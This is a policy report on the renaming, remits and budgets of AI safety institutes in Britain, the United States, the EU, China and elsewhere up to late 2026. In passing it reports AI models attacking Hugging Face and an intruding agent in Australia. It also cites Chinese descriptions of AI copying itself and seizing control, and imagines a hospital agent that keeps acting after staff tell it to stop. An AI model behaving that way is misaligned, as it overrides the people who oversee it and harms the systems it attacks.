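The AI Safety Institute's hiring matched its remit. In a progress report in early 2024, it announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would lead its work on societal impacts. It had 23 technical researchers by then and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year.

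On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in July 2024, announced the institute's fourth name at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of defence and foreign ministers. In his speech (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*), he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" but added that Britain had to mitigate AI's risks to gain its benefits.

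### What changed in the remit

The government explained the change in a press release on the day. Ten days later, it did so again in a letter from Kyle (2025) to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, and in a written statement to both houses, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The table compares them with the 2023 remit.

| Subject | November 2023 | February 2025 |
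|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included |
| Cyberattacks | Included | Included |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Only cybercrime in general | Named, with a new criminal misuse team working with the Home Office |
| Disinformation and persuasion | Included | Not mentioned |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Excluded |
| Privacy, psychological harm, trust in institutions | Included | Not mentioned |
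| Weak safeguards and insecure models | Included | No separate entry, but partnerships with cyber security bodies |
| Loss of control | Included | Missing from the press release, but covered in the letter and statement |

Kyle excluded only bias and freedom of speech by name. He did not mention several other social harms, so the institute could still study them if it described them as security threats. Persuasion research continued, and later in 2025 researchers from the institute, including Summerfield, published experiments with nearly 77,000 people on how chatbots change political opinions.

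The most confusion was about loss of control. The press release doesn't mention it, and in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) reported in Fortune that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on "AI running amok". That was a reasonable reading at the time. But in his letter Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and wrote that the government could not ignore risks "from the models themselves".

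Ministers also insisted that little had changed. "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," Kyle said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the same press release that removed bias from the institute's focus. In the written statement he said that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 remit, in which DSIT listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the first things to evaluate. It could still fairly describe how most of the staff had spent their time.

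Kyle told Onwurah that his department was addressing bias in other ways, through its assurance work and the Fairness Innovation Challenge. But the challenge's 2024 awards equalled only 0.7 percent of the institute's budget for 2025–26, and the department has since shifted its assurance funding towards highly capable AI. Citing Responsible AI UK would have made Kyle's case stronger, though its researchers don't have the institute's access to leading models before release and can't easily take over the work that depends on it.

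### How people interpreted the renaming

Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute under both names, treated the new name as a clarification. He said in the press release that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". The 2023 remit supports his claim for weapons and cyberattacks, if "security" has its wider 2025 meaning.

Others saw the remit narrowing. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, objected that the government had "explicitly cut out" any attention to bias. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".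 TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* overstated the shift, since the remit also covers chemical weapons and images of child abuse, which aren't cybersecurity problems.

Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, welcomed signs that the British institute might investigate military uses of AI. But she feared that "under the banner of security" it would check systems superficially and clear them before they were ready. Her concern was different from the complaint about a narrower remit, which people sometimes attribute to AI Now. She wanted evaluation independent of partnerships with industry. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced a partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests.

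Meyer suggested that Britain was falling in line with Washington. That week both countries had refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. The timing suggests a link but proves little by itself, because the Munich Security Conference was also an obvious place to announce a name with "security" in it.

Records of how the institute divided its staff and grants between subjects before and after February 2025 would help test these explanations. Hogarth's account would be mostly right if the institute had hardly worked on bias before then, and the critics would be mostly right if projects on discrimination ended early or lost their renewals. These records wouldn't settle whether the name was a signal to Washington, because a minister can send a signal without changing any research. Settling that would require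 evidence of motive, such as notes of meetings with American officials. Kyle may also have had more than one motive, since he could have dropped bias because he thought it belonged elsewhere and been glad that Washington would approve.

The public evidence suggests that the institute's scope narrowed, but only to a limited extent. It had recruited a director for societal impacts and, Meyer reported, had invited grant applications on subjects such as bias in transport and emergency services, so it did lose some of its earlier scope. But it kept its research on persuasion and loss of control, which a body devoted to cybersecurity would have had little reason to keep. In July 2025 the junior minister Feryal Clark told Parliament that the institute gave governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI" (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*).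 Her description of its purpose did not mention security.

Later events slightly weaken the idea that the institute's change of name was a signal. British ministers never avoided the word "safety" the way the White House did in its research priorities. In October the AI minister gave a speech titled *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). By then Britain had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose government planned to abolish DSIT, according to Computer Weekly, but the institute kept its name.

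### The budget before and after

When it launched the institute, DSIT promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money, but DSIT did not say how much that funding was. The June 2025 spending review, the first after the renaming, gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

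That amount covers four years and is not an increase in annual funding. DSIT (2025) allocated £66 million for 2025–26 in its research plans and then £60 million a year until 2029–30, to "maintain current operations". This is a cut of 9 percent in the first year, followed by a freeze. If prices rose by 2 percent a year, the 2029–30 budget would buy about 16 percent less than the 2025–26 one. The first settlement under the new name therefore brought no lasting increase, although the name may have helped to prevent a larger cut.

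The increase came in October 2026, after the incidents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute "an additional £120 million" for testing, research and technical standards, but gave no time period. If the money is spread over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute will have £100 million a year, two-thirds more than planned.

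The trade association techUK, which had asked for more money for the institute, puts the Budget's AI security package at more than £415 million in *Budget Bytes* (2026). The institute's £120 million is 29 percent of that. The rest is for biosecurity and cyber defence, including AI tools that detect disease outbreaks or find weaknesses in computer networks. Those projects could limit the damage if someone used AI to make a pathogen or attack a power station, but they don't make AI systems less likely to cause harm, so most of that money isn't safety funding as defined here. Because "AI security" covers both securing AI and using AI for security, the total looks much more relevant to safety researchers than it is.

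More money won't give the institute new powers. It still can't stop a company from releasing a model, and *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder.

### Grants for alignment and control

The institute publishes its budget as a single line, which doesn't separate loss of control from weapons or cyberattacks. Its three main grant programmes are more informative because each had its own call for proposals.

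| Programme | Opened | Announced size | Largest grant | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | October 2024 | £8.5 million, with £4 million in the first round | £200,000 | AI's effects on society and essential services |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5 million | £200,000 | Misuse, critical industries, human oversight and control |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £15 million, later £27 million | £1 million | Making AI systems pursue the goals people intend |

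Only the Systemic Safety Grants opened under the institute's old name. The institute ran them with UK Research and Innovation, and they covered the settings where people use AI models, not just the individual models. A team might study how deepfakes spread, or what would happen if many banks relied on the same faulty model. Alignment was not the main subject, even though the programme's name included "safety".

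Less than three weeks after the renaming, the government opened the Challenge Fund to researchers worldwide. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* presents it as a way to build public confidence and increase adoption, but one of the fund's aims was to "ensure oversight and control of these highly capable systems". Hogarth also named human oversight of autonomous systems as a priority, in SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. By early March, researchers had good evidence that work on loss of control was still welcome under the new name.

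The Alignment Project is the clearest sign of growth. An intruding agent like the one in Australia raises an alignment problem for its maker. The institute invited complexity theorists, economists and cognitive scientists to apply, as well as AI researchers. The project's first partners included Canada's AI safety institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which also offered computing credits.

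OpenAI and Microsoft joined the fund in February 2026, and it grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute awarded the first grants to 60 projects in eight countries and planned to open a second round that summer.

Grant funding for alignment and control therefore grew under the security name. The Alignment Project alone is more than three times the planned size of the Systemic Safety Grants. But its £27 million isn't all public funding, because it includes money from companies and philanthropists. The AI Security Institute puts its own grant funding at more than £15 million, while the headline sums of the three programmes add up to £40.5 million. The institute could also have moved staff away from loss of control while its outside grants grew, although nothing in the government's public statements suggests this.

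The name probably didn't cause the growth. Loss of control was in the remit from the beginning, and the Alignment Project might well have gone ahead whatever the institute was called. At most, "security" made the work easier to defend to ministers who had no patience with "doomsayers".

Company money also raises Khlaaf's concern about independence again. OpenAI and Anthropic help to pay for the Alignment Project, and together they have offered up to £200 million in model credits for the government's new biosecurity laboratory. The institute tests both companies' models. A critical report on OpenAI would now concern one of the institute's own funders, though neither arrangement shows that the institute has treated either company leniently.

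## Safety and standards: the American institute

The American counterpart of Britain's institute has also dropped "safety" from its name. The Commerce Department founded it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Under both names, it received about $10 million a year and tested advanced models by agreement with the companies that make them. Its influence has fallen more than its budget. In June 2026 President Trump put the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's eavesdropping and code-breaking agency, in charge of deciding which models are dangerous enough for special review.

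### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order, published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), covers many subjects, including workers' rights and consumer protection. Two of its instructions mattered most for the future institute.

Biden gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The guidelines had to include procedures for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. NIST also had to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity.

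He also invoked a law that gives presidents some control over industry for national defence, and told the Commerce Department to make companies report on their most powerful models. Companies had to describe their training plans, their red-team test results and how they protected their model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who steals them run it.

Until the department set its own threshold, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. At that theoretical top speed, a cluster would reach the general threshold for models in

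10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds

or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs would take longer, because clusters don't reach their theoretical maximum.

The order also covered loss of control. It listed "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" among the dangers that could put a model in the reporting category. Companies that had tested whether a model could copy itself had to report the results even before NIST issued its guidance.

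The Commerce Department announced the institute the same week, in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), to help carry out the department's duties under the order. In May 2024 the institute published its strategy, which was based on the ideas that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. According to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, the institute planned to work on problems including a lack of standard measurements for the most advanced models and underdeveloped methods of testing them.

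NIST also reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other leading developers.

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Soon afterwards he issued an order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on January 31, telling three of his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's. The revocation removed the basis for compulsory reporting. The institute could continue because the Commerce Department had set it up and its agreements with developers were voluntary.

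### What changed in June 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name on June 3, 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The criticism was odd because the institute couldn't regulate anyone. The closest thing to regulation had been the reporting rule, which ended in January.

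The table compares the institute's founding plans with the tasks that the department gave CAISI.

| Subject | Founding plans, 2023–24 | Statement of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced models | Included, for emerging risks and known impacts | Included, for risks to national security |
| Agreements with developers | Signed with OpenAI and Anthropic | Included, still voluntary |
| Standards and guidelines | For safety, security and testing | For security, and to help industry write voluntary standards |
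| Authenticating AI-generated content | Included | Not mentioned |
| Partnerships with universities and civil society | Included | Not mentioned |
| Other governments | Coordinate with allied safety institutes | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation |
| Foreign AI systems | Not among the tasks | Assess their abilities, adoption, weaknesses and possible backdoors |
| Service to industry | One partner among several | Industry's main contact in the government for testing and joint research |

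The department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That wording could exclude many risks that are harder to demonstrate. Testers can check whether a model gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent, but it is much harder to show that a future model would escape its operators' control, a danger the statement doesn't mention.

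It does ask CAISI to look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior", but only in the systems of America's adversaries. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, and the methods for finding one don't depend on where the model was built. CAISI's staff could therefore develop a test on a Chinese model and use it on an American one. With so little money, though, they would probably start with the work the department asked for. CAISI has since published a comparison of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with leading American ones, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

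People disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in an opinion article, called the renaming a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". In a statement by MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission". Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to make CAISI permanent, has also said the institute had many of the same functions under both administrations.

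MacKenzie's view fits the institute's main technical work, testing, but Carvao's fits its international work better. The institute had been founded partly to coordinate with other governments on safety, and it now had to protect American companies from those governments' rules.

The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. That is broadly right, but Biden's order already dealt at length with cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen model weights. And according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models, still held the title of head of AI safety at CAISI in July 2026.

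### About $10 million a year

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives the same figure for each of the institute's first three fiscal years.

| Fiscal year | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | Received |
| 2025 | $10 million | Received |
| 2026 | $10 million | Received; Congress had set this as the maximum |
| 2027 | $28.0 million | Requested; no final figure by late November 2026 |

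The renaming therefore came with neither a cut nor an increase.

Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI in 2026, not the $55 million that is sometimes reported. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the instructions that Congress attached to the spending law. NIST must spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement science, of which "up to $10,000,000" is for expanding its AI efforts through CAISI. That leaves at least $45 million for NIST's other AI work. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than twenty other organisations also distinguished the two sums in an April letter asking House appropriators for more money.

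For fiscal 2027 the president asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, according to the June NIST slides from Gates and Szakal. They don't explain why the starting point is $11.0 million when Congress had allowed only $10 million. NIST may have added money from its general AI budget, but that is a guess. The slides show an increase of $17.0 million, but the two parts of it that the House Science Committee described add up to $16 million, which leaves another $1 million unexplained.

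Gates and Szakal say the increase is meant to support testing for threats, but also to bring faster innovation, wider use of American AI abroad and "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". Money for the last three aims isn't safety funding.

Congress had not settled the matter when fiscal 2027 began in October. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a draft on November 12. Later that month Senator Chris Coons, a senior Democrat on the committee, said Congress still had to agree on overall spending totals, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. The White House was already asking for exceptions in the next stopgap law, under which CAISI would probably have to keep working on about $10 million.

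### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed his own order on advanced AI models on June 2, 2026. It was a reduced version of a draft he had planned to sign on May 21 but rejected a few hours before the signing, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is mostly about defending computer networks. It never uses the word "safety", though it favours "responsible AI adoption". Its section on advanced models sets out the following process.

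1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cyber agency, CISA, develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations. They also set a threshold.
2. A developer that chooses to take part asks the government whether a model it is building crosses the threshold.
3. The NSA director decides whether to designate it a "covered frontier model", after consulting officials such as the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA.
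4. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure, such as power or hospital networks, against attack.

The order's 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, who would normally get it before the public does. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes the 30 days as coming before public release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a review could be much shorter.

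NIST has only a consulting role, even though a year earlier the Commerce Department had listed cybersecurity first among its examples of risks CAISI should test. CAISI's 2025 remit gives it the lead on unclassified evaluations, and the new tests are classified, so CAISI and the NSA could divide the work sensibly. But the NSA decides which models get the special review, and the order doesn't require the director to consult CAISI.

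The two presidents' orders would cover different models. Suppose one company trains a model using twice Biden's computing threshold, and it is very good at answering questions about dangerous viruses but bad at hacking. Another company takes a model trained with a tenth of the threshold and specialises it in finding software flaws. Biden's interim rule would have required a report on the first model but not the second. Trump's process could cover the second, but it would exclude the first because its tests measure only cyber ability.

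Testing is a better way to find models with dangerous hacking abilities than counting the operations used to train them. But the new order has no equivalent process for biological weapons or loss of control. CAISI could still test a model that knows about biological viruses under one of its voluntary agreements.

Three days later Trump issued a memorandum on AI for national security. It requires the systems that defence and intelligence agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", the Congressional Research Service reports. The June 2 order doesn't provide for testing whether the models that companies sell to everyone else meet this standard of control.

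The order came with no new money. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had made no specific 2027 funding request for the clearinghouse it has to set up. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Trump told the budget office to look for existing grant programmes that could support "advanced AI vulnerability detection". That phrase could mean finding weaknesses in AI systems, which might count as safety funding, or using AI to find weaknesses in ordinary software, which would not. The rest of the order suggests that he mainly meant ordinary software.

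### Objections to the order

The White House's order rules out compulsory licensing or approval of new models. JURIST reports that the White House contrasted working "hand-in-hand" with industry to what it called Biden's top-down approach. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who co-chairs the Congressional AI Caucus, criticised the order for what it still allows companies to release.

The Congressional Research Service found that a voluntary process could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the threshold covered too few models, or the review was too short. It also warned that storing sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would make those systems a target for attackers.

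The process may be less voluntary than it looks. According to the same analysis, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company that knows the government can do this may not feel free to decline an invitation from the NSA.

Mingyan Liu makes a different criticism in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 9, 2026). She argues that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. She also objects that the government has published no criteria for choosing trusted partners. This matters commercially as well as for security, because a bank or power company on the list gets the newest models before its competitors.

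Liu wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the tests. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA, and cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision.

Her proposal would catch some technical errors. The centres would be independent of the AI companies but not of the Defense Department, which pays for much of their work and also contains the NSA. The other agencies that the director must consult already provide a small check, though they work for the same president.

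The White House doesn't appear to have replied. Officials could argue that if the threshold were public, companies would know how to stay just below it, or hostile governments would learn which attacks American agencies fear most. That would justify keeping the tests secret, but it is a poor reason to withhold the criteria for trusted partners.

### CAISI loses influence

Transformer describes three setbacks for CAISI before Trump signed the order. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, a decision attributed partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without giving a reason. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

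The ban on publishing conflicts with the president's April budget request, which included $5 million partly for CAISI to publish evaluations of leading models. If Congress grants the money and the ban remains, CAISI will have funds for reports it can't release.

CAISI also had little say in the government's most important decisions about particular models. It seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models a few days before the Commerce Department blocked them, and its new head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on their technical capabilities. But Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle between people close to the president, including Sacks and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. It found that CAISI also played only a marginal role when officials delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

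Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it was still testing advanced models. Britain's institute has more than three times as many staff. The safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found problems and reported them privately, but outsiders can't check while its assessments stay unpublished.

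### Putting the centre into law

Congress never passed a law to establish CAISI, so a commerce secretary can rename it, give it new tasks or close it. In January 2026 Obernolte announced a bill to make CAISI permanent. He argued that it was unhealthy for each administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", MeriTalk reported.

The House Science Committee unanimously approved his bill on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year, twice what CAISI receives but less than the $28.0 million the president had requested. Obernolte proposed raising the figure to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need.

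Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supports the bill, but he seems to have changed his account of CAISI's purpose. In January he told the committee that standards were "the focus that they should have". In July, the week OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked the software company Hugging Face, he told Obernolte that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". FedScoop reports that he wanted it to recruit talented people for "the important work of testing and evaluation", and acknowledged that private companies could easily pay them more.

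If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new session in January 2027, its supporters will have to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers by then. The sum could then be larger, because Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the $100 million.

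## The words other governments use

In the first half of 2025, Britain and the United States both took "safety" out of the names of their AI institutes. American officials had also begun to remove "responsible AI" from research programmes. Few other governments changed their terms in the same order. The European Union has kept "trustworthy AI" since 2019, and China has one word for both safety and security, so it can't easily swap one for the other. But many governments now present AI testing as a way to get people to adopt the technology.

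### European terms and European money

On April 8, 2019, the European Commission's expert group on AI published its guidelines for trustworthy AI, after receiving more than 500 comments on an earlier draft. The group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, according to ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines*. Altiorem's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* lists the group's seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, environmental and societal wellbeing, and accountability. The group also wrote a checklist for companies that build or use AI. The Commission planned to test it that summer, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019).

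This list already included most of the ideas that American officials later added to or removed from their documents. For example, "human agency and oversight" covers much of what American officials now call control. European officials could therefore change their emphasis without changing the term.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, turned several of the requirements into law for high-risk uses such as hiring. A company that sells a hiring model in Europe will have to show that it is accurate and robust, and that a person can override or stop it. The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to test them and reduce the risks. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. In July 2025, a month after the US government took "safety" out of its AI institute's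 name, the Commission published a code of practice to help these developers comply. The code's "Safety and Security" chapter lists loss of control as one of four risks to assess.

By then the Commission had turned to competitiveness. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), published in April, describes trustworthy AI as "pivotal for economic growth" as well as crucial for fundamental rights. It promises to make compliance with the AI Act easier, particularly for smaller companies. Most of its large sums are for computing:

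- InvestAI is meant to "mobilise" €200 billion of AI investment, public and private.
- Within InvestAI, €20 billion is for up to five "gigafactories", computing centres with more than 100,000 advanced AI chips each.
- Supercomputers and smaller "AI factories" account for €10 billion between 2021 and 2027.
- GenAI4EU has close to €700 million for generative AI in fields such as manufacturing, robotics and medical imaging.

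The first figure is the least reliable guide to public spending. According to the European Policy Centre's *A first look at the EU’s AI Continent Action Plan*, only 10 percent of that figure is new money, and the plan may lack the resources to match its scope.

The sums that clearly pay for safety work are much smaller. TAILOR, a European research network on the foundations of trustworthy AI, received about €12 million from 2020. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, equal to about 1.3 percent of the GenAI4EU budget. The work includes tests for loss of control and for whether AI would help with weapons. Some GenAI4EU projects may also make systems more reliable, so the real gap could be narrower. The Commission also supports facilities where companies test AI in hospitals, factories and farms, but it describes their purpose as getting products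 ready for use. These tests might reveal dangerous faults or just help companies tune their software.

The EU then delayed part of the Act, though it kept "trustworthy AI" as its official term. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that this amending law moved the duties for high-risk systems, the first of which had been due in August 2026, to December 2027 and August 2028. A company selling a hiring model now has 16 more months before the Act requires it to test for bias, and probably less reason to pay for those tests early. The Omnibus also tightened some rules by adding bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

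### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so English translators have to choose. In September 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, used "safety" in the English title of its guidance, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). Xinhua, the state news agency, used "security" in the title of its report on the same document, *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). An American translation of a Chinese standard for chatbots, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), uses both words. Its full title begins "Cybersecurity Technology", and the Chinese title uses *anquan* in both places.

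"Safe and controllable" (*anquan kekong*) is even harder to interpret. *新一代人工智能治理原则*, whose subtitle means "developing responsible AI", lists it as one of eight principles. A government expert committee, 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会, issued the document in June 2019. If a hospital in Chengdu installed an AI agent to answer patients' questions and book appointments, the agent could fall short of "safe and controllable" in three unrelated ways.

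A Chinese AI system might run on American chips that Washington could stop supplying. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, listed export restrictions by "certain countries" as a safety risk because they could cut off chips, software and tools. Chinese regulators had a similar concern in the mid-2010s, when they pressed banks to buy "secure and controllable" technology that foreigners could not cut off or tamper with. Foreign suppliers complained that this meant buying Chinese technology.

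The agent might also give a patient an answer that the Communist Party considers politically harmful. TC260 listed "ideological security" among the things AI-generated content could threaten.

An AI might also keep changing appointments after staff told it to stop. TC260 covered the extreme version, in which AI copies itself, acquires resources and tries to "seize control from humans".

A Chinese ministry could spend money for "safe and controllable AI" on domestic chips or censorship software. A Western safety researcher would probably not think of either use, and neither counts as safety funding as defined here.

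### Two versions of the Chinese framework

In 2024, TC260 listed 26 risks in the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework and put humans losing control of AI last, among the ethical risks. It gave the subject more attention in the second version, published in September 2025. The table draws on the first version and on three accounts of the second: Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Jiang's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025), and SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

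| Subject | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Classes of risk | Flaws in the technology; dangers in its use | Adds wider effects on society and the environment |
| Loss of control | Last risk on the list, as a future possibility | Also a governing principle, with emergency shutdown measures |
| Weapons | AI could help non-experts make them | Adds that training data may contain weapons knowledge, which tools for looking up documents can extend |
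| Open models | Flaws can spread when developers reuse a model | Adds that criminals could train malicious models more easily |
| Jobs | A brief mention of changing views on employment | Warns of a marked fall in demand for traditional labour |
| Grading | The concept only | Five levels, based on a system's intelligence, use and scale |
| Advice | Arranged by type of user or company | Arranged by stage of a system's life |

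Jiang's article in the state newspaper China Daily highlights version 2.0's warning that AI might become self-aware and compete with humanity for control, but TC260 had described nearly the same danger a year earlier in version 1.0. The more important addition was guidance on how to respond. Sheehan and Singer report that a new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control and requires people to keep the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations, the drafters suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control". Europe's AI Act similarly requires a stop button or an equivalent for high-risk systems.

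Sheehan and Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considered whether the framework was written mainly for foreigners. Two facts suggest that officials meant it for use at home. They released it during China's own Cybersecurity Week, when they could have waited a week for the UN General Assembly, and the first version had quickly led to Chinese standards. The framework does have an official English translation and calls for international cooperation. It still isn't binding, and Sheehan and Singer point out that control of political content has driven most of the binding AI rules.

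TC260 released a third version on September 14, 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), its guiding principle is to strengthen awareness of risk and ensure that AI is safe and controllable. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean opinion article, reports that the new version gives AI agents and robots their own risk categories. Each agent should have a unique identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve its riskiest actions. The hospital in Chengdu would have to limit what its agent could change without a person's approval.

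The clause on export controls, which the OhmyNews article describes as the most striking in the new version, was also in the 2024 version, so it is weak evidence about recent American policy.

### Chinese standards are easier to trace than Chinese grants

TC260 issues technical guidance, and its frameworks lead more directly to standards than to research grants. Sheehan and Singer report that four months after the first version of its framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. Ten days after the second version, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. A new term can therefore affect a Chinese company even if no laboratory receives money for it.

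China does not appear to publish a total for AI safety research that can be compared with the British institute's £66 million. The National Natural Science Foundation of China has a research plan for explainable and generalisable AI methods. "Explainable" is close to what American officials call interpretability, but a method that generalises better may make AI more capable without making it safer.

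China's counterpart to the British and American institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing organisations. In *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, Geopolitechs expected a new Chinese-led international body to take over the association's role, so the association's future is uncertain too.

### Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India

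These five governments all use "safety" or "safe", usually alongside "trust" or "trustworthy". Their published budgets are hard to compare because each covers something different.

| Country | Official terms | Institute | Published money | A recent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Safety | Canadian AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Joined Britain's Alignment Project in July 2025 |
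| Japan | Safety; trustworthy AI | AI Safety Institute, February 2024 | No comparable figure | Made trustworthy AI the theme of its national plan in December 2025 |
| South Korea | Safety; trust | AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | $7.2 million over four years, for research on AI-generated content | Brought its AI Basic Act into force in January 2026 |
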